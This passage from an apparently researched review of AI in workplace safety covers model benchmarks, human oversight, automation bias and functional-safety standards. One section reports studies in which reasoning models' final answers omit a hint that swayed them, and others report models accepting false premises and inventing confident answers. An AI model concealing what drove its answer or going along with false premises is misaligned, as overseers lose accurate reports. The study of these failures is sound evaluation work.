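κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who assigned the categories at random in these proportions would agree about 56% of the time. A program that classified everyone as fit would match the physician 72% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

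The perfect agreement is a reason for suspicion. A second doctor who had a 95% chance of agreeing with the physician about each worker would match all 134 judgements only about one time in a thousand. The physician had been responsible for the company's health checks for more than three years, and every worker in the study had been there for at least three. The workers' records may have contained the physician's earlier restrictions, so the service could have copied them without any medical reasoning. Vella and colleagues don't say whether they removed such entries. Even if they did, agreement with one physician doesn't show that the service's judgements were correct.

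People often disagree even on simpler tasks, such as sorting written job descriptions into standard occupations, which researchers do to estimate workers' exposure to dust or noise. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that human coders agree only 51–56% of the time. Its system, which gives a language model entries from a coding index, was 42.6% accurate on 36,062 descriptions. It needs no expert-labelled examples for each new set of codes, as older programs did. For example, an influential 2017 study, cited in *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026), used 1,000 hand-labelled accident reports to compare six programs on just 11 categories.

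When experts disagree this much, a mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) compares models' coding of police crash reports with the official records, without assuming that either is right when they differ. It also counts how often a model declines to choose a code. The Italian study would have been stronger if a second physician had independently judged the same workers and if the service had been allowed to answer "not enough information".

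### Hazards in laboratories and on building sites

Tests with prepared answers avoid some of these problems. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models, mostly from 2024, on laboratory safety. GPT-4o scored highest on the text-only multiple-choice questions, with 86.55%. Fifty students and postdoctoral researchers averaged 65.52% on a sample of the multiple-choice questions, and the best of them scored 83%. But they had to answer from memory, whereas people in a laboratory can look things up. GPT-4o had also helped to draft the questions, although the study found no sign that this made them easier for it.

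The models did worse when they had to list the hazards in a described scene without any options to choose from. None covered as much as 70% of the expected points. For a scene in which students were heating ethanol and toluene in open containers, GPT-4o repeatedly mentioned the risk of fire but left out burns from hot containers and the harm from breathing the vapour. Across the models, the average score was 70% for the most common hazards but only 53% for ways people might do the work improperly, which depend more on what is happening in the room.

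GPT-4o-mini had the highest score for listing hazards, partly because it wrote longer lists. With the number of hazards fixed, the larger GPT-4o did better. A marking scheme that only counts the expected points will favour a model that lists 30 hazards, but a supervisor with five minutes before a shift needs to know the three most important ones.

Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *LABSHIELD*, also tested people with open-ended questions. They recorded 164 tasks in real laboratory settings with cameras on a robot and asked about hazards and safe plans. The scores below are percentages.

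| | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 87.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 |

The multiple-choice scores alone greatly understate the gap between models and people. On open answers, GPT-5.2 scored 12 points higher than the older GPT-4o but 34 points below people. Stronger models released since then have probably closed some of this gap, but only a new test could show how much.

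*SafeBuild-Bench* (Cui, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on inspection photos from more than 50 construction locations in China. Kimi-K2.5 had the best overall score, 60.7 out of 100. Asked to describe the hazard in a photo or confirm that there was none, it failed badly on 304 of 1,114 photos. In about 158 of these, it described a plausible hazard that didn't meet the experts' criteria, and in another 94 it reported a hazard in a safe scene. A much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, failed on 495 photos, mostly by missing real hazards.

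The researchers used a small model's uncertainty to find difficult photos, so scores on ordinary site photos would probably be higher. They give no scores for human inspectors working from the same photos. The failures were concentrated in scenes involving guardrails, scaffolding, signs or housekeeping, where the danger depends on a rule or a small detail rather than on one obvious object.

The complaint about context is therefore weaker for language models than for an injury model, because a user can supply what is missing, but only if they know that it matters. People at the Italian site presumably knew that electricians work outdoors in August, yet the service still left climate exposure off the electricians' list.

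### When the question contains a mistake

Suppose a manager types: "Last Tuesday's gas test showed that the tank was safe. What protective equipment does the crew need for today's entry?" Most importantly, the crew needs a new gas test, because the tank may no longer be safe. A model that responds only with a sensible list of harnesses and helmets would answer the question but overlook this danger.

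*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) measured how often models go along with medical questions they should challenge. The researchers removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions, so a careful doctor would reply that none of the remaining options was right. Five leading models still chose a wrong option in 55–81% of cases on one set of 500 questions and in 53–82% on another set of 490.

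These rates may be higher than in conversation, because an exam format pushes a model towards choosing an answer. On average, the models gave inappropriate answers to 30% of 861 open-ended health questions and to 78% of 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke such answers. Instructions to put safety first reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The 30% rate is probably the better guide to ordinary use, and it would still be far too high for advice about entering tanks.

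Language models can differ widely in how often they invent answers. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on the user's own device with 110 questions that had false premises, including some about things that don't exist. The tested model invented an answer to 69.1% of the 110 questions, while three comparable small models did so for between 7% and 26%. It wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions, and its stated confidence stayed near 100% almost regardless of whether it was right.

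These were general-knowledge questions, but the difference between models would matter in a safety office too. If staff ask 1,000 questions a year and 50 contain a false premise, the worst of these models would invent about 35 answers and the best about 4. Staff couldn't use the model's confidence to identify the invented answers.

*Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that models that accept images still struggled to recognise questions with false premises, although training on such questions helped considerably. A workplace example would be asking whether the guard on a saw is locked when the photo shows a saw without one.

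Before buying a language model, a company could test whether it corrects false assumptions in users' questions. *MedRedFlag* (2026) uses real patients' questions, lists the false assumptions in each, and checks whether the answer directly corrects every one. A safety department could do the same with a few hundred of its own past questions, including some that rely on outdated gas readings or name the wrong solvent.

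Language models can assess data, as the Italian service did when it found real gaps in a risk assessment. But the evidence suggests that they don't do it reliably, especially when nobody asks them to. Better models may well warn that workers at a site could be under-reporting, but even they can't find the injuries missing from the log, because those injuries aren't in the prompt either.

### A reason in writing

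A language model can generate an explanation of its answer, but the factors mentioned in that text may not be the ones that affected the answer. Researchers test this by asking the same question with and without a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B when the hint is included, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the professor.

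*Lie to Me* (2026) applied this kind of test to reasoning models, which write out their working before giving a final answer. The working was counted as faithful if it acknowledged the hint, which it did in 69.7% of cases by one scoring method and 82.6% by another. Given the 13-point difference, neither figure is precise, but both imply that in a substantial share of cases a reader of the working wouldn't learn about the hint.

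The final answers could be much less open. These are the three models with the largest gaps.

| Model | Hint acknowledged in the working | Hint acknowledged in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

The researchers counted these cases by searching for keywords, so they treat the figures as a rough measure of the gap. The gap still matters in practice because many products hide the model's reasoning or show only a summary, and a manager who reads only the final answer may miss the influence that decided it.

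*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair point, because an explanation can be incomplete without being made up. The professor's opinion might lead a model to look again at option B and find a good argument for it. The written argument would then be a real part of the process, but only a part. A manager may need the missing part most. If she writes "our contractor thinks the tank is safe", she needs to know whether the answer depends on the gas readings or on the contractor's opinion.

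She can find out by removing the sentence and asking again, several times because the output varies. If the model approves the entry in 16 of 20 runs with the contractor's opinion and in 7 of 20 without it, the opinion is affecting the answer, regardless of the reasons the model gives.

Written reasons also have an advantage over a SHAP chart or heat map, because people can check whether they are true. Suppose the answer is "The procedure requires a gas test within the last hour and the last test was on Tuesday, so the crew must not enter." The manager can look up the procedure and the date of the test. If both reasons are true, the conclusion is justified, even if the model reached it in some other way.

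This makes opacity less of a problem when somebody has to justify a decision to a worker or an inspector. It helps much less when an engineer wants to predict how the model will behave, because a language model's network is as opaque as one that analyses camera images, and usually far larger.

### Invented rules and generic hazards

An injury model can give a wrong number, but a language model can also cite a regulation that doesn't exist. This can happen because a made-up section number looks much like a real one and may be just as likely as text. The tests described here don't measure how often this happens with workplace regulations. In the known legal errors from the Italian study, the service instead left out checks that the rules required.

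A hallucination rate alone wouldn't be enough to judge the danger. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist. They then graded the answers by what could happen if a clinician acted on them. Safety departments need the same distinction, because a made-up exemption from gas testing could kill a crew, while a made-up reference for a correct rule wastes someone's time.

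Companies can't assume that pasting the real regulations into a prompt will improve a model's answers. When Zhou and colleagues gave models two passages from official safety documents along with each question, most of the models, including GPT-4o, did worse. The researchers suspect that accurate but general passages distracted the models from the details of the case. They used a basic search method to find the passages, and a better one might not have this effect.

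Plausible hazards that don't apply to a workplace are harder to spot than false citations, because a citation can be looked up. "Ensure adequate ventilation and watch for trip hazards" is reasonable advice for almost any workplace, and a risk assessment made of such sentences can look complete although nobody has visited the site. Before language models, careless assessments often had blank sections or another company's name in them, which could warn an inspector. A model can now produce a tidy assessment in a minute. Workers may also stop reading a list of 20 hazards if only three apply.

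Language models are safest to use for tasks where people can check the output against a document. *Large language model-based screening of substances and their composition* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested how ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted chemical ingredients from the safety data sheets of 59 cleaning products, comparing the results with lists that people had made by hand. A company can check a sample of its own sheets in the same way. If a model lists the hazards of a building site, somebody still has to inspect the site, because no document contains the correct answer and AIHA holds safety professionals responsible for whatever they communicate, with or without AI.

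## Human oversight of automated safety decisions

Companies that hold a safety professional responsible for a language model's draft assume that she can find its mistakes. They make the same assumption when they ask somebody to check the output of cameras, alarms and risk scores and overrule it if necessary. Such checks work only if the person has the means to notice an error and act on it. In many experiments, people who made the final decision made a good system's results worse.

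### What a person needs to catch an error

To catch a system's mistake, a supervisor needs information that the system lacks, time to use it, the skill to judge the case herself, the authority to overrule the output, and a reason to suspect it. If each condition were met in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all five would be met in only 33%. The conditions a supervisor can meet differ a lot across three common safety decisions.

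| | Machine stop | Fatigue alarm in a lorry | Monthly risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra information | The operator sees her own hand | The driver knows how he slept | A supervisor knows what has changed on site |
| Time | A fraction of a second | Seconds or minutes | Days |
| Skill | Little use at that speed | Weakened by tiredness itself | Varies between supervisors |
| Authority | An emergency stop button | Often the dispatcher's, not the driver's | Usually the site manager's |
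| Reason to suspect | None until the machine keeps moving | Plenty, if most alarms are false | None for a site with a low score |

Nobody can usefully review a machine stop as it happens. If a supervisor took two seconds to confirm on a screen that somebody was approaching a robot arm, and the arm took another half second to stop, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second would cover 4 metres in that time. If the arm stopped automatically, they would cover 0.8 metres. People can still test the detector beforehand with the gloves that operators wear, and afterwards check in person that the area is empty before restarting the arm.

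A fatigue alarm allows slightly more time for human review, but no one person has everything needed to judge it well. The driver knows whether he was squinting into a low sun, but a tired driver is a poor judge of how tired he is. The dispatcher is alert, but she can't see him and may have a delivery target to meet. A company could let either of them take the lorry off the road but require both to agree before it continues, so that their mistakes would mostly cause delays.

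A monthly risk score leaves time to investigate, but only high scores prompt anyone to do so. A supervisor who visits a safe site because of its high score will discover the mistake. Unless the company also chooses some visits at random, it may discover that a low-scoring site is dangerous only when somebody gets hurt.

### When a person makes the result worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well the two did it together. To compare results across different tasks, the study used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores.

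People with an AI system scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people without one. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unassisted people. But the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever of the two did better alone, so on average the experimenters would have got better results by leaving the task entirely to that one.

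The average does not show the large difference between tasks. One group of experiments illustrates this difference well because they all used the same design and software accuracy.

| Task | Software alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photos | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People were better than the software at identifying birds, and the two together did better than either alone. People were worse than the software at spotting fake reviews, and their corrections lowered its score by four points. In the pooled results, the combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better alone, and fell 0.54 short of the software where the software was better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the software's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good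 at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves.

A company that wants supervisors to adjust a model's injury scores should first check whether the supervisors predict injuries better than the model does. If they don't, it would be safer to have them correct errors in the model's input data, such as a record that wrongly lists a press operator as new, than to let them change the scores directly.

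A human reviewer who is wrong more often than the software may still be worth having if she catches a failure the software missed that would have killed somebody. Her errors matter much less if she can order a stop but can't cancel one the software has ordered.

Newer systems haven't changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. People using it scored 0.53 higher than people alone. Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, and in these the combination scored 0.35 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. The review also excluded simple predictive models, so it is evidence about language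 models as safety advisers, but hardly about fatigue alarms or injury scores.

### Seeing how the model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people catch more errors when they can see how a model works. They recruited 3,800 people online to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Everybody saw the same eight facts about each flat, including its size and its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. They all saw the model's prediction, and some also saw its formula. The formula used either two of the facts or all eight, and both versions gave the same predictions for ordinary flats.

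Both versions added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers designed a test around this weakness. They presented ten ordinary flats, then one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and then an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The predicted price for the invented flat was far too high.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the formula corrected the price of the three-bathroom flat less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices typical of the whole country, gave the same result. The two-fact formula helped people guess what the model would predict, but people who saw the eight-fact formula were worse at this than everyone else. Even people who could guess the model's predictions well were no better at noticing when it was wrong.

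The numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms were on the screen, so everyone had the information they needed, but they probably lacked a reason to be suspicious. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to take in that they overlooked the odd flat. A model helped people with the ordinary flats, but on the flat with two bathrooms, people with a model of either kind made larger errors than people with none.

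The participants were members of the public with no particular expertise, and nobody's safety was at stake. Two of their 12 flats were unusual, whereas a good press detector might miss one reach in 100,000. They also had no production manager waiting for them to restart the line, and they didn't have months of experience with the same system. An operator might do better than they did because she knows her machine, or worse because she hasn't seen an error for two years. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly warn that the tasks and people in their 2024 review may not represent practical use.

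### Correct reliance and blind reliance

An explanation can improve people's average results and still make them worse at catching errors. Suppose software classifies 100 machines as safe or unsafe and gets 90 right. Without explanations, inspectors accept 63 of the 90 correct answers and reject 5 of the 10 wrong ones, so they are right about 68 machines. With explanations, they trust the software more, accepting 81 of the correct answers but rejecting only 2 of the wrong ones, so they are right about 83. Reporting only the total would make the explanations look successful, although the inspectors now miss eight of the software's errors instead of five.

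The evidence on explanations is difficult to interpret. The 2024 review found that neither explanations nor displays of the software's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 review, AI systems that explained their answers produced larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, since the experiments with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Even if explanations did cause the gain, people may have accepted more correct answers without rejecting more wrong ones. Tests of a safety system should therefore count separately how often people accept its correct outputs and how often they reject its wrong ones.

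### Systems that people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. In a well-documented case from June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, off Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. More than 30 hours earlier, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose, and the receiver had switched to estimating position from speed and heading, without accounting for wind or current.

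A separate radio-positioning system on the bridge was still working, but the officers didn't use it to check the satellite system. They had the time, skill and authority to do so, but the satellite system had been reliable and they had no obvious reason to doubt it that day.

No trained model was involved, so the case isn't evidence that such models cause more of this behaviour than other equipment does. But it shows that a second source of information is of little use unless someone has the routine job of comparing it with the first. Software could also have compared the two positions and sounded an alarm when they disagreed.

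### Alarms that people stop answering

People can also become too sceptical. When most alarms are false, people learn to ignore them, switch them off or respond slowly, which safety professionals call alarm fatigue. With the injury model whose flags are right 3% of the time, the chance that a supervisor's next 20 flags are all false is slightly more than even. She might understandably ignore the twenty-first, even though it is as likely to be right as the first.

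In 2013, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, cited estimates that 85–99% of alarm signals from medical devices needed no action by staff. It had received reports of 98 serious events involving alarms over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. Reporting was voluntary, so the true number was probably higher. The causes included alarms that staff had turned off and alarms that nobody could hear, so more accurate alarms alone wouldn't have prevented all of the events.

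Even accurate alarms can be useless to operators when too many sound at once. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in July 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is too little time to investigate a fault. Adding a well-designed alarm based on a trained model to such a control room could make matters worse, because it would compete with the others for the operators' attention.

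Raising an alarm's threshold makes people take each alarm more seriously, but the alarm also misses more real dangers, and people may stop checking for dangers themselves. A company should therefore decide how many alarms a day its staff can properly investigate before it chooses the threshold. If the threshold that keeps alarms to that number misses too many dangers, the company needs a better detector or a physical guard.

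### Managers who can't follow their tools

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The survey covered software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, including tools that track fatigue, health and safety. Among managers who used such software, 27% said they could not follow the logic of its decisions or recommendations, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

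Yet 60% thought the tools had improved their own decisions, crediting more information, greater speed and more autonomy. They may be right, since a person can benefit from advice without understanding how a program produced it. But the survey measured only their opinions, and a manager who can't follow the logic will often find it hard to tell whether a decision was good. Extra speed can also leave too little time for checking. Not all the tools use AI, so some managers may have been confused by an ordinary scheduling program with badly documented rules.

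Nearly 90% of managers said that their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel. The OECD adds that researchers still need to find out how well these safeguards work. A firm can have a complaints channel even if its managers cannot see why the software gave a worker a particular score.

### What Norwegian inspectors found

Norway's labour inspectorate has used machine learning to select companies for inspection and to help inspectors on site. EU-OSHA says only that the selection tool "appears to target high-risk companies with a significant degree of precision". A study partly written by the inspectorate's staff gives more detail on the second use.

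In *Creating Explainable Dynamic Checklists via Machine Learning to Ensure Decent Working Environment*, Flogard, Mengshoel and colleagues had seven inspectors try software that writes a checklist for each workplace. The software used data from 59,989 past inspections to choose items likely to reveal a violation. As the inspector filled in answers, it suggested more items and showed which earlier answer had most influenced each suggestion. The inspector could also look up the estimated probability of a violation for each item.

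Between March and October 2022, the seven inspectors used the software in 69 inspections and ordinary checklists in another 171. The table gives the average number of violations they found per inspection.

| Industry | Ordinary checklist | Software's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels and restaurants | 7.50 | 9.03 |
| Construction | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| Other | 2.78 | 3.53 |

Across all industries, the average rose from 3.70 to 6.02. More than half of the increase came from inspectors using the software more in hotels and restaurants, where they find more violations anyway. Flogard and colleagues call the increases outside construction significant, but if their margins are standard errors, as they appear to be, a difference as large as the one in hotels and restaurants would occur by chance about one time in eight. The inspectors were also volunteers and chose which workplaces to visit with each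 kind of list.

The inspectors mostly liked the software. They said it led them to violations they wouldn't normally have thought of, and they found the probabilities and reasons useful. However, they found the changing lists harder to memorise and said using them took more attention. Every inspector who used the software in the trial had access to the explanations, so the study can't show whether they improved decisions.

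The software also performed worse in the field than in tests on old data. After adjustment for the mix of industries, 24% of its items revealed a violation, compared with 32% and 50% in two earlier tests. In construction, inspectors marked a quarter of the items as irrelevant. An expert can easily dismiss an irrelevant item but will find it much harder to notice that an important one is missing.

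Inspectors' approval isn't good evidence that a system chooses the right companies. Ekle (2025), in *Arbeidstilsynets inspektørvurdering*, describes a form on which Norwegian inspectors record their judgement after a visit. They rated the choice of workplace as good in 96% of 17,578 inspections in 2023 and 2024, although they found no violation in about a quarter. Ekle warns that inspectors often choose the workplace themselves, so they are in effect confirming their own choice.

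Inspectors can also use the form to record what they notice but have no time to pursue. They can recommend a return visit, name the problem, such as ergonomics, and add comments. These notes could help correct a risk score, since injury records often lack this kind of context. Inspectors assigned a priority for a return visit after 63% of eligible inspections in 2024, up from about a quarter in 2021.

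### Losing the skill to disagree

A person who rarely does a task may become worse at it, and so less able to correct the system that took it over. If the detector on a press misses a hand once in two years, the operator gets almost no practice in dealing with a failure. Schulte and colleagues found 35 sources on workers' dependence on AI and loss of skill, but only nine reported primary research. In HSE Review (2026), JC Sekar objects to apps that find the hazards in a photo, arguing that people who rely on them stop thinking. This is an unusual objection from someone who runs a safety software company, but he offers no data.

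Some of the best measurements of whether people lose skill after using automation come from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced software for spotting growths during colonoscopies. Beforehand, experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without the software, the figure was 22%. The clinics didn't assign patients to the two periods at random, so some of the fall may reflect a change in patients. If the doctors did lose skill, a safety inspector who has used an automatic hazard finder for months might also miss more hazards when it breaks down.

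### Blaming the nearest person

Companies often assign a person to supervise an automated system and then blame that person for its failures. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. After the Tempe crash, the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, although investigators also blamed the company's poor oversight. The operator did bear some responsibility, but companies should expect people's attention to drift when they watch a system that seldom needs them.

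Investigators of the *Royal Majesty* grounding blamed the officers for relying too much on automation, but they also faulted the cruise line's poor training and the design of the bridge equipment. Each finding identified a problem that someone could fix.

Blame also changes how people use a system. If a dispatcher ignores a fatigue alarm and the driver crashes, the log will show that she overruled the software. No one is likely to discipline her for acting on a hundred false alarms, so she will learn to act on every alarm, whatever the driver tells her. At a company that punishes late deliveries instead, she will learn to ignore the alarms. Either way, the company loses the judgement it put her there to provide. Before holding her responsible, it should ask whether she had the information, time, skill and authority to do better, and any reason to doubt the output.

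### Remedies and how well they have worked

Having people judge a case before they see the output is simple and has some evidence behind it. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,000 new participants to price every flat before introducing the model, and again afterwards. People who could see the model's formula corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers also changed other things, including the amount of practice. A safety manager could do the same by writing down which five sites worry her most before she opens the monthly scores, then investigating where the two lists differ. This won't work for a machine stop, and it takes time that a busy supervisor may not have.

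Pointing out unusual cases is also promising. In the fourth experiment, some people saw a note saying that the flat had a peculiar combination of features. For them, showing the formula did essentially no harm. A risk score could come with a similar note, such as "this site has a machine that appears in none of the training data". But somebody has to program the software to recognise what is unusual, and if every second case had a note, people would soon ignore the notes as they do other alarms.

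Showing the software's confidence has less support, because it had no effect in the 2024 review. People may not know how to act on "82% confident", and the figure can be badly wrong for a worker in clothing that was not in the detector's training data.

Dividing the work between people and software may work better than asking a person to review all of it. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate parts of a task to people and software in advance, too few for a clear result. In the 2026 review, combinations with some division of labour did better, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two performed better alone. At a robot cell, the software could watch the entrance while a person checks that the cell is empty before each restart, without either having to check the other's work.

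Training on known failures is sensible, but these reviews and experiments didn't test it. Ordinary practice doesn't seem to be enough, since people in the first experiment who had practised on ten flats, seeing the real price each time, still corrected too little for the flat with three bathrooms. Howard suggests virtual reality for teaching workers to recognise hazards, and the same equipment could simulate a detector that misses a hand or a gas sensor stuck at a normal reading. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into real X-ray images so that screeners see threats often enough to keep looking for them.

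The OECD's *AI and work* reports that training workers and consulting them are both associated with better outcomes for workers. Employers who consult may also treat their staff better in other ways, so this doesn't show that consultation caused the better outcomes. In the survey of managers, almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers or their representatives. Reinhold, Järvis and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for worker management*, recommend involving workers in the design, evaluation and use of these systems. They also describe how software that dictates each step can take away workers' freedom to meet a target in a way that doesn't hurt them. For example, a warehouse worker with a sore shoulder might alternate heavy and light items, but the designers of a picking system are unlikely to allow for this unless somebody tells them.

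Consultation can also reveal what the people checking a system need to see. The Norwegian inspectors asked why certain items were missing from their checklists. The designers had explained only the included items, which inspectors could already judge by looking at the workplace.

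## Proof of safety: engineering standards and legal duties

A press can close on a hand too quickly for anyone to intervene, so its maker has to show in advance that the system for stopping it will almost never fail. Engineers have long done this for light curtains, relays and ordinary software. They start with an exact statement of what the device must do, but nobody can write a complete one for a system trained on images.

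### How engineers justify a light curtain

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. Its main standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024) discusses how the standard relates to trained models. Much like the hierarchy of controls, IEC 61508 puts making the machine itself safer first, guards and protective devices second, and warnings to users last.

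The safety case for a light curtain, a protective device, begins with a specification, such as "if anything breaks a beam, cut the power within 30 milliseconds". Engineers then link each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out and the tests that check it. If the machine fails to stop, they can trace the failure to the faulty line.

They also need a target failure rate, which IEC 61508 sets through four safety integrity levels. For a function in frequent use, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and each further level is ten times stricter. According to Steimers and Schneider, how much risk is tolerable depends largely on a tacit social consensus, which can change after an accident, as it did with nuclear power in Germany.

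For hardware, engineers can calculate the failure rate from the known rates of the parts. Suppose either of two switches can cut the power, each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average, and the system tests both at the start of every eight-hour shift. If the failures are independent, the chance that both switches fail in the same shift is about

(8 ÷ 100,000)² = 6.4 in a billion

which is 0.8 in a billion per hour. But perhaps 1% of failures disable both switches at once, because they share a cabinet that can flood. Those failures alone would happen once in 10 million hours, 125 times as often as the independent ones. Two cameras would have the same weakness if their models had learned from the same pictures, since both might miss a worker in unfamiliar clothing.

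Software fails because of design mistakes, not wear, and those mistakes remain until someone corrects them. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods for writing, reviewing and testing code, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. Engineers rarely have enough operating hours to measure the software's failure rate, so they infer from the use of these methods that it is good enough. Ordinary safety software thus also relies on an argument, but what ISO/IEC calls a "robust body of knowledge" supports that argument.

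### Three million hours without a failure

A maker who can't use that argument for a trained model might try to prove its safety by testing alone. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million hours, the test must be so long that a device with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a failure:

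e^(−T ÷ 1,000,000) = 0.05, so T = 1,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3 million hours

| Level | Dangerous failures allowed | Failure-free hours needed | One device | 1,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 2 | Fewer than 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |

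These times assume that the devices run day and night. If one failure occurs during the level 2 test, the required operating time rises to about 4.7 million hours. Running 1,000 devices at once makes the test feasible, but only if they all have the same software and work in conditions like the buyer's. If the maker retrains the model after 100 days, the earlier hours no longer count in full, because the new version may make different mistakes.

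Hours in which nobody approaches the machine are also very weak evidence that a detector works. The press operator in the earlier example reaches in 200 times a day, or 25 times an hour. A detector that missed one reach in 100,000 would fail about once every 4,000 hours. If every miss is dangerous, that is 250 times the failure rate allowed for level 2. To meet the target, the detector could miss no more than one reach in 25 million, and showing that would take 75 million reaches without a miss. A test rig with a dummy hand that reached in once a second would need nearly two and a half years to make that many. Its reaches would also be so similar that millions of them might count as only a few independent tests.

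Simulation can produce varied reaches much faster, but it includes only the gloves, lighting and postures that somebody thought to program, so it can't show how the detector handles any others.

### A specification made of examples

Testers of ordinary software save time by testing around boundaries. If a heater must switch off at 80 degrees, they try 79, 80 and 81, and can reasonably expect from the code that 100 will work too. Steimers and Schneider point out that this is much harder for AI because the range of possible inputs is huge. If a system detects people in pictures, a tester can't list all the borderline cases, and the system may recognise a person in one posture but miss them in another.

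In machine learning, the training data largely take the place of a specification. If no training image shows a kneeling worker, the model has no example of how to respond to one, and there is no written requirement a reviewer could use to find the omission. This problem exists even without distribution shift, because nobody has fully stated what the model should do in the conditions it was trained for.

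ISO/IEC's list of obstacles to verifying AI systems includes the lack of a prior specification, limited test coverage and the difficulty of separating one behaviour from another. In conventional code, an engineer can often correct how the program handles gloves without changing the rest. Retraining a network to recognise gloves may also change the numbers it uses for bare hands, so the engineer has to repeat the tests for both.

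Some trained models are easier to justify than others. According to the technical report, a model can be transparent and complete enough to meet functional safety requirements where a known scientific relationship governs the result. For example, an engineer could check a model that estimates a forklift's stopping distance from its speed and load against the laws of motion, but could not do the same for a model that detects people, because no such law describes what a person looks like.

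Models that keep learning after installation are the hardest to justify, because their behaviour drifts away from what was tested. ISO/IEC warn that continuous learning can also overemphasise common data and overlook rare but critical conditions. For example, a press detector that updated itself on 50,000 ordinary reaches a year might get slightly better at detecting those but worse at detecting a rare reach from an unusual angle.

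### Eight sources of risk

Steimers and Schneider drew on research, draft laws and work on standards to list what can go wrong with an AI system. When they checked the list against fatal accidents, they found that it lacked hardware faults and added them. Three of the eight sources of risk on the final list concern how a system treats people: unfairness, loss of privacy, and the degree of automation and control. The other five affect reliability: complex tasks and surroundings, lack of transparency, attacks, hardware faults and immature technology.

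Some of the ways a trained model can fail have no close equivalent in a light curtain. Researchers have made image classifiers misread traffic signs by putting specially designed stickers on them. Such patterns are normally deliberate, but Steimers and Schneider don't rule out that noise from a failing sensor could have a similar effect. Trained models also need far more calculation and data transfer than ordinary software, so there are more points at which a hardware fault can cause a wrong output. Some research suggests that neural networks suppress part of this error, but nobody can reliably predict how much.

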